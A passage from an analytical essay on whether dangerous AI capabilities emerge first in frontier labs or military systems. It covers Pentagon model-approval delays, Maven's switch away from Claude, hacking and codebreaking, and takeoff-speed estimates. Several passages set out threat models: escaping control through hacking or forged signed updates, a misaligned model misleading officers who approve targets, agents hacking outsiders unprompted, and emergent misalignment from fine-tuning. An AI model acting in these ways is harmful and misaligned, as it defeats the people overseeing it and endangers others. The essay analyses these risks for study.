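| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | On GovCloud by 12 November 2025 (44) | 22 November 2025 (54) | – |
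| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | 15 January 2026 (35) | 15 January 2026 (35) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 (about 56) | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 25 June 2026 (about 110) | – | – |

Most of these dates come from suppliers' announcements of successes. A model that never reached a defence network would have no such announcement, so the table probably makes the typical wait look shorter than it was. The two entries for 23 May 2025 show how out of date an approved model could be. On that day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) reported clearance for Claude 3 Haiku and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 4 to the public the day before. Nineteen days later, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 only as possible future additions.

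A higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait. Claude was offered at the secret level six months before AWS was approved to host it for sensitive unclassified work. Palantir, a contractor that makes data-analysis software, already had a platform accredited at IL6, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would be available there. The press release in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) lists the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The table uses the date of that announcement, though some of the models may have gone live on another day.

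GPT-4o also received top-secret approval a few weeks before secret approval. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) dates the unclassified approval to 3 September 2024, and the top-secret approval followed in January 2025 (DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*). Phillips describes the secret-level approval as covering Microsoft's OpenAI service as a whole, so the figure of about 270 days is right only if that approval included GPT-4o.

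By then suppliers had begun to offer fairly recent models on classified services. Amazon Bedrock launched on AWS's top-secret service on 13 January 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was less than three months old (AWS News Feed, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret*, 2025). The secret-level service opened that November with a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025). The same model had reached GovCloud only about ten days earlier (AWSInsider, *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model*, 2025), though being available on GovCloud doesn't mean a model is approved for defence use.

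GPT-5.2 has the shortest wait in the table, and it joined a service that had held authorisations at every level for almost a year. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the faster access to requests from government customers. The later GPT-5.4 took about three times as long to clear IL5 on AWS, where OpenAI's models needed a new approval. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the date, and an AWS newsletter (2026) names the model. The wait evidently depends a good deal on whether the supplier has been through the process before.

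### The 30-day rule

In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War complained that the models it was using were months or years old. It told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. To speed up approvals, it set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also wanted offices to more readily accept one another's authorities to operate, so that they don't repeat the same security work.

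GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds six days after the memo, too soon for the memo to have made much difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a better test, and it missed the 30-day target. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, told Nextgov that defence users were getting it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). Some defence users had already been using a preview for several weeks, so a few may have had the model in about 30 days. The same update added Gemini 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026), which had been available to the public since December.

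Dahut thinks Google is faster than its rivals because it separates government users by software instead of building them separate data centres. She was selling the product, but her explanation is plausible because a company that runs one system for everybody has less to rebuild for each new model.

An unnamed Pentagon official said in August 2026 that the department had recently integrated a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. The claim appeared in a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The article doesn't identify the model or the network, and the official was answering critics who thought the Pentagon was slow. "Integrated" may mean only that the model appeared in the portal's menu. Still, Google's service was already approved and running there, so four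 days is believable for an update.

Deployment on classified networks depends on a set of agreements from spring 2026. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists eight firms that will put their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some of them mainly supply chips or cloud services. Federal News Network pointed out at the time that nobody had said when the models would arrive. At least some had arrived by September, because a senior official was then comparing how military users reacted to ChatGPT and Grok on a classified targeting system.

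ChatGPT and Grok took far longer to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported on 12 January that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised Grok on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that it was bringing ChatGPT to the portal. Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI expected an early July launch. Both chatbots arrived on 31 August, 231 days after Hegseth's promise and 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

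This delay is weaker evidence of the age of the models on Pentagon networks than it seems, because defence offices could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, where they had held IL5 approval since September 2024. The months of security testing before the August launch were for a new supplier and a new product on the portal. If later versions of ChatGPT reach the portal as quickly as Gemini's updates, the seven-month wait will have happened only once.

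### When the clock doesn't start

The 30-day period starts at public release, so it never starts for a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A lab could also use a new model internally for six months, then release it to the public and the Pentagon on the same day. That would satisfy the rule, but the armed forces would still be six months behind. The memo doesn't define "public release", so it is unclear whether the period would have started when Claude Mythos Preview went to selected partners or two months later, when Anthropic sold a model of that class to everyone.

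Faster procurement would not end the Pentagon's wait for Anthropic's models, because it broke with the company early in 2026 over limits on military use. On 1 September, AWS (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1, which it called Anthropic's most capable frontier model, on GovCloud. Civilian agencies and contractors could use it there, but most of the Defense Department could not, and the department's wait for that model has no end date.

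The NSA, which is part of the department, is an exception. Officials told the Times that the agency was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. They didn't say when this began. If it began before Anthropic's general release in June, the NSA's access lag was negative.

### Access without integration

GenAI.mil quickly gave many Pentagon staff access to generative AI. The team behind it, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, began with four pilot projects in December 2024 (Clark, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*) and opened the portal a year later. A senior Army official recalled that staff who saw the first pop-up wondered whether someone had hacked their computers (quoted in Lexington Institute, *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*).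 Nextgov reports that the portal had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

They mostly use it for office work. In one of the Pentagon's examples, a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency drafted statements of work in hours instead of weeks. In another, a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months, a job that would otherwise have taken several years. These gains may be large, but none of this work connects a model to an operational decision.

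A model on a government network can be much less useful than the same kind of model at home, even for office work. In September 2026 a US official described paying for Claude privately and finishing in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official said that GenAI.mil had no programming interface through which other software could call the model, wasn't connected to the official's inbox, and didn't let the official build agents.

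The ratio of twelve to one is a single person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different systems. The complaint about agents also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's figures. By April, users had built more than 100,000 agents on the portal with a Google tool that turns a plain-English description into an agent. A few weeks later the department claimed hundreds of thousands. Perhaps the official meant agents that can act in other programs, such as email, which would be hard to build without a programming interface. An agent confined to the portal can summarise a document that someone uploads but can't retrieve one itself.

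A defence office may get a new model 30 days after release but be able to use it only through a chat window. Inside a lab, the same model soon has tools and code to work with. This difference matters for the labs-first argument because, for some purposes, the office is still waiting after the model arrives.

### Maven and the move off Claude

The best-known case of integration is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps analyse intelligence and has suggested targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. It used Claude until 2026. Anthropic was the first AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. US forces were reportedly using Claude in their opening operations against Iran at the end of February 2026, just under 16 months after the announcement that Claude would be available on Palantir's secret-level platform.

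Those 16 months are a rough upper limit on the first integration lag. Claude may have been in serious use in Maven long before the war, and the version running by then was probably newer than the ones announced in 2024. No public record gives the date when a particular model first handled live targeting data.

The effort needed to remove Claude suggests that it was deeply connected to these networks and that staff could not simply switch it off. President Trump allowed six months, which ran out around the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Officials quoted in the Times article in August had put the figure at close to 100 percent, though Michael and the officials may have been counting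 different things.

In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest suppliers to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to hold off, though the Pentagon said the reprieve was temporary. According to Federal News Network, military users had been slow to give up Claude because many people across the government considered it better than the alternatives.

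Maven itself switched much faster, even though people were using it to choose targets in wartime. Michael said on 10 September that all of its work had switched "months ago", which suggests July at the latest, less than five months after the break. He also said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was a leading figure in the dispute with Anthropic, so his review of its product deserves some scepticism.

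The first model to enter a system like Maven needs a secure host, connections to military data, and users who know how to use it. Most of this is already in place for its replacement. The January memo requires systems to have standard connections, so that programme managers can replace parts as quickly as commercial firms do. If that works, integrating each new model could take only weeks of testing, even though the original project took a year or more.

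Suppose a lab uses a new model for six weeks before release, the Pentagon gets it four days after release, and Maven's engineers need another two months to switch. The total gap is about three and a half months. At the earlier example's invented risk of 1 percent a month, the lab would have about a 3.5 percent chance of losing control before the army was running the model too, compared with 11 percent for a gap of a year. Premise 4 would still be true, but it would be much weaker evidence that the lab loses control first.

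The example uses the most favourable access lag anyone has claimed, and its two-month switch is a guess. It also applies only to models that companies release to customers and that the Pentagon is willing to buy. Faster procurement would not give the Pentagon access to a model that a lab keeps to itself.

### Britain and NATO

No comparable series of dates is public for the allies, so outsiders cannot work out their access lag for each model. The allies have mostly announced infrastructure. NATO completed its purchase of a version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements, and planned to start using it within 30 days. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for Google's air-gapped cloud in September 2025, less than four months after DISA had cleared it for secret data in the United States.

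Neither purchase shows which models the allies' staff can use, or how old those models are. Both purchases depend on American suppliers, and a British office would still have to meet British security rules. British forces are therefore unlikely to get American models regularly before American forces do. France could in principle deploy models from its own developer, Mistral, more quickly, though these have generally been behind the best American models.

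## Capabilities that might appear first in military or intelligence systems

Armed forces that buy a lab's model get it after the lab does, however fast they approve it, but they don't have to wait for a lab if they build a system themselves. Premise 5 of the labs-first argument is that no system armed forces build themselves becomes dangerous before the labs' models do. Outsiders can only partly test this premise, because the people best placed to refute it hold security clearances that limit what they can disclose.

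The capabilities most likely to appear first in military or intelligence systems are domain-specific, meaning they involve doing one kind of task very well and don't carry over to others. A chess program has this kind of capability, as would a system that recognises submarines in sonar recordings. Neither needs a frontier lab's budget, so the labs' lead in money and chips matters less.

Whether such a capability would refute premise 5 also depends on what the system could do with it. An AI system that can break into computers could use that skill to escape from the people running it. One that recognises tanks in photographs could get many people killed, by mistake or on orders, but that skill would hardly help it escape.

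### What a state has that a lab lacks

Intelligence agencies' clearest advantage is secret data, such as intercepted messages, recordings of foreign radars, and software flaws that the manufacturers don't know about. A lab that trains its models on public and licensed text has little of this.

States can also attack people with the backing of their own law. An intelligence agency can break into a foreign ministry's network as part of its job, while a company's staff could go to prison for doing the same. The agency can therefore use real operations to improve its systems.

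Some weapons need test facilities that no software company has. Before the Stuxnet worm wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, the United States and Israel reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. A state may also want models that refuse fewer requests, though AI labs already have them.

The table gives a rough judgement of five abilities in which a state might be ahead.

| Ability | Who appears to be ahead | General or narrow | Could it help a system escape control? |
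|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Labs in automated hacking, states in secret flaws and existing access | General | Yes, directly |
| Codebreaking | Labs on the public record; the true order is unknown | Narrow attacks, found by general models | Yes, if the system can also plan and act |
| Control of drone swarms | Armed forces | Narrow | Hardly, but it could make an escaped system harder to stop |
| Target selection | Armed forces | Narrow, becoming general | Mainly by misleading the people who rely on it |
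| Electronic warfare | Armed forces | Narrow | Only by cutting operators' links to their machines |

### Hacking

A cyberattack takes two skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding weaknesses in software, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into a way to crash a program or run one's own code on someone else's machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately for Claude Mythos Preview.

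Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, based partly on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

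The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

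*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, instead describes the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. The disagreement matters to companies deciding what to patch, but less for escape, because the model is very good at both skills on either account.

AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks when testers instructed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the model completed all 32 steps of one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and no one was responding to the attacks. A military test range could supply trained defenders, so an armed force might learn sooner than AISI how well a model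 performs against them.

OpenAI has since reached a similar point. On 1 September it said that its Astra model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Hacking is one of many things that both companies' general-purpose models do well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that such a model can hack outsiders without being asked.

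No state has published a comparable record, but states have long had powerful hacking tools. The NSA, the American eavesdropping and codebreaking agency, built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017, and the NotPetya worm used it a few months later. EternalBlue was extremely dangerous and existed first inside a military agency, but it could not plan, and people had to decide where to send it.

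A frontier model with a stock of such exploits, however, could do things that the same model could not do at the lab, because it would combine the lab's general ability with the state's secret knowledge. This is the most serious threat to premise 5, and it is plausible because the NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally. Outsiders don't know which tools the agency has connected to these models.

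### Codebreaking

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of civilian researchers in cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key cryptography was possible. It lets people who have never met exchange secrets, because anyone can lock a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient holds the key that unlocks it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Academics in the United States published the general idea in 1976 and essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ revealed its part only in 1997.

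Public-key cryptography protects messages, so it shows a lead in the science more than in codebreaking. Differential cryptanalysis is a closer example of a lead in codebreaking. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies the differences between the encrypted versions. Certain patterns appear slightly more often than they would by chance, and they reveal information about the key.

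Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher from the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. IBM kept the technique secret after talks with the NSA, which also knew about it, and civilians outside IBM discovered it about sixteen years after IBM did.

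Both leads depended on a few gifted mathematicians, who didn't need huge budgets or rare chips. An agency could have the same kind of lead now. But premise 5 is about AI systems, so it would hold even if NSA mathematicians already knew every weakness that AI has found, unless the agency also had a machine that could find or exploit such weaknesses.

Civilian AI labs have models that find cryptographic weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a piece of software. The other targeted a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected any system in use.

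According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude spent about 60 hours on the HAWK work. The AES attack covered seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher with the same key length uses ten. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the HAWK result is very easy to check because anyone can run the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme within a few hours. The AES attack only speeds up an existing method, so experts have to examine the argument itself.

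Willison (2026) quotes Green, who called AI a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability". "Public" is a sensible qualification, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what they could already do.

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a new line of attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that governments were adopting and that are designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic agreed that there was no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

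Two days later the NSA told the owners of national security systems to replace older encryption faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it privately. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. American agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the administration had been discussing the problem in secret since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption in use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

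VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied with the pause. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three had. One said that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The statement doesn't mention a pause.

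The two companies also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is consistent with the reports that they had agreed to a long pause, though it reads like an objection to one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research.

According to the public record, AI with strong codebreaking ability existed first in civilian labs, in models that no army was yet using. The NSA's alarm is weak evidence that it had nothing better. If the agency already had a stronger system, it would have learned less from the labs, but it would still have wanted them to keep quiet, much as it preferred that IBM keep quiet in the 1970s. The public might not hear of such a system for decades.

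Codebreaking could help an AI system escape, because passwords, software updates and commands to machines all depend on cryptography. A system that could forge the right signatures might pass off its own code as an approved update, but it would also have to know where to send the code and what to do next. A specialised codebreaking machine at an intelligence agency would probably lack those abilities, though its owners could do enormous harm with it. At civilian labs, a model that finds a cryptographic weakness can also write software and carry out long plans.

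The NSA may move some of this work into the government. It is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. Even under such rules, the capability would first exist in a lab's model, but cleared staff might be the first to turn it into a working attack.

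### Drones, targets and jamming

Armed forces are more plausibly ahead in abilities tied to military hardware. In October 2016, American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The drones kept formation and made decisions together without a person steering each one. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 in 21 tests, some of them mock dogfights, with safety pilots aboard. Frontier labs could not have run either experiment because they have no fighter jets.

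The software in these tests was narrow. A program that has learned to fly in formation can't rent a server or deceive an engineer, and small drones' batteries run down quickly. A swarm could still attack the wrong people before anyone recalled it, and it would be useful to a more capable system that had already escaped control.

AI target selection also began as a narrow task. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

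If Abraham's account is right, an army using a fairly simple system came close to a passive loss of control, in which human approval is a formality. Lavender wasn't trying to deceive the officers, but a misaligned general-purpose model in the same position might, because it could choose what to show them and how to explain it. Maven already runs on general-purpose models, so a system both inclined and positioned to mislead officers would probably come from a civilian lab.

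Civilian labs are least likely to be first in electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radios and radars. American law forbids private jamming, and the recordings needed for training are mostly secret. Around 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called BLADE to build jammers that could learn to counter an unfamiliar radio signal during a battle, without engineers analysing it first. A later programme applied the idea to countering radars. Little is public about how well today's systems work.

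A jammer is a very narrow military system, but jamming can indirectly weaken human control. Once an enemy can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, an army has a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone, even though the pilot can't call them back while the link is cut.

These three abilities could undermine premise 5 only under the broader definition of loss of control, which includes disasters caused by machines that never resist their operators. For example, two armies' automated systems might respond to each other faster than their commanders could intervene.

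### Models adapted for armed forces

Most military AI that could be both general and dangerous will probably start as a lab's model. The Pentagon has asked for changes to such models. Contract records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit include a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The request appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, worth up to $200 million.

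OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it, but the records don't settle this. The lawsuit had asked only for final documents, and none of those released was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then told Biddle a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Pentagon evidently wanted such a model, but it is unclear whether it got one.

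Other adapted models are already in use. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refuse less often when working with classified information. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, custom versions of the civilian chatbots, reached the Pentagon's portal in August 2026, but TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes their purpose as routine work.

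Armed forces have good reasons to use a model that refuses less, because an analyst studying a bomb attack needs answers that a chatbot should probably not give to a stranger. Reducing refusals adds little capability, since training a model to refuse hides an ability without removing it. Labs keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and Anthropic used one in its tests of Mythos Preview. A low-refusal model in the Pentagon would therefore be a variant of the lab's model, and its dangerous capabilities would have existed in the lab first.

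Training a model on classified data would change it more than letting it read that data. When Microsoft installed GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud in 2024, the model could read secret files but could not learn from them, so the secrets stayed out of its weights. The Pentagon could use the "strategic training core" in its infrastructure request to train models on such files. A model trained on years of intercepted traffic or on the NSA's collection of software flaws might gain abilities that no civilian version has.

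One way to tell whether a dangerous capability originated in a military system is to check whether the lab's own version of the model, with its refusals removed and the same tools attached, could do the same thing. If it could, the capability originated at the lab. A capability that the model gained only from secret data or military training is military in origin, even though the model's skill at planning and writing code came from the lab.

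An army could also receive a well-behaved model and accidentally make it misaligned while adapting it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. About a fifth of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming were then misaligned, including malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. No one has shown that training for military work has this effect, and much would depend on the examples.

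Such a model would be an exception to premise 5, but it could not exist until the lab had trained the original. The delay might be short, because adapting a model takes far less time and computing power than training one. The lab's safety tests would not cover what the army had added, so someone with the right clearance would have to test the military version again.

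## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

If AI improves slowly, an army that integrates each new model three months after the lab began using it is almost level with the lab. But if AI improves very fast, the lab could go from a useful assistant to a system that nobody can control in those three months. Premise 4, that armies get new models late, therefore supports the labs-first conclusion only if AI improves enough during the delay.

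Whether civilian labs or armed forces first have dangerous AI depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People debated this well before frontier labs existed, and the main positions imply different orders of events.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave slow takeoff its usual definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19 percent a year, followed by faster growth, whereas world output has recently taken more than twenty years to double.

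Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to transform the economy. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, and expects a system that is mediocre at this to come before one that is very good at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he points out that a human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. A modest improvement in a mind's design may therefore greatly increase what it can do. He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, but keeps accelerating if each leads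 to even slightly more than one.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so their failure to develop it is weak evidence of how hard it is to develop. AI developers constantly aim for useful abilities, so they should get them more gradually.

In a slow takeoff, AI would be extremely useful for years before it could escape human control unaided. Armed forces would have time to connect it to their data and weapons, and strong reasons to do so. By the time a lab trained a system able to escape, they would already depend on its recent predecessors. The first serious failure could then be military, perhaps because officers had stopped checking a fairly weak system's output.

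A fast takeoff supports the view that dangerous capability will first exist in civilian labs. A model could go from manageable to uncontrollable inside the company while the army was still integrating a much weaker version. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and inertia would probably keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. Armies may be less hesitant to adopt such systems, since US forces reportedly used Claude in war long before any takeoff was complete.

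Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quantifies the dispute. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work, weighted by its value, to AI that could do all of it. Davidson's model estimates this time by dividing the extra "effective compute" needed by the speed at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Its growth depends on how fast spending rises and chips and methods improve. This growth speeds up during takeoff because AI attracts investment and takes over more of the research.

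Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with roughly a 25 percent chance of less than one year and a 10 percent chance of less than three months. He also thought going from full automation to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

The total gap, from a lab's first real use of a model to an army's integration of it, was about three and a half months in the earlier example of a fast switch in Maven. That is a tenth of a three-year takeoff, so an army that far behind would experience most of the process first-hand. But in a three-month takeoff, the lab's AI could do all cognitive work while the army's could still do only a fifth of it. Davidson's estimates therefore suggest that a fast-moving army would probably have advanced AI before takeoff ended, with perhaps a one in ten chance that it would miss takeoff entirely.

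Davidson's model included better chips and more spending, both of which take time. At Forethought, a research group in Oxford, he and Daniel Eth asked in 2025 what would happen if AI took over all AI research and improved only the software. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good, so the AI researchers running on the same chips work four times as fast. The next doubling of the total needs twice as much effort but takes only half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the researchers become only about 1.4 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long.

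In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years into one. At three times the recent pace, a gap of three and a half months would contain almost eleven months of progress, and at ten times the pace, nearly three years.

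Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1 for frontier AI research, or how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the researchers. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Forethought's percentages are best treated as informed guesses.

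### The lab's lead in doublings

A simple calculation shows how speed and delay trade off. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the total gap is *L* months. Then:

**lab's lead in doublings = L ÷ d**

The lab's model is 2 to the power of that number times as capable as the one the army has integrated.

| Doubling time (d) | Total gap (L) | Lead in doublings | Lab's model compared with the army's | Basis |
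|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 6 | 64 times | Illustration |
| 4 months | 2.5 months | About 0.6 | About 1.5 times | Illustration |
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 2.5 | About 5.7 times | Illustration |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 1 | 2 times | METR's trend in early 2026, with the Maven example's gap |

METR's trend tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of software task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Growth was about threefold a year before 2024, and METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. The post's forecast was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

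METR's later work gives little sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A single doubling time is therefore less reliable than it was a year ago.

This calculation measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It leaves out how reliable the model is beyond that rate, whether it can deceive a suspicious opponent, what its goals are and what it is connected to. Danger does not rise in proportion to time horizon. Several doublings might make no difference to whether people can control a model, and the next might let a model complete an escape that earlier models always failed to complete.

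The calculation is more useful for comparing delays than for measuring danger. Shortening the delay from 24 months to 2.5 cuts the lab's lead from six doublings to about 0.6. Capability would have to double every 12 or 13 days to restore the six-doubling lead. A shorter delay makes it more likely that an army integrates a model before the labs reach a dangerous one, while faster progress makes it less likely. If the delay and the doubling time change by the same factor, the lead in doublings stays the same.

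For models that the Pentagon can buy, the delay has so far shrunk by more than progress has sped up, so access has become much less of an obstacle. The 420-day delay before GPT-4 reached a top-secret network equalled about two doublings at the old rate of one every seven months. GPT-5.2's 35-day delay equalled about a third of a doubling at the newer rate. Both figures leave out internal use and integration.

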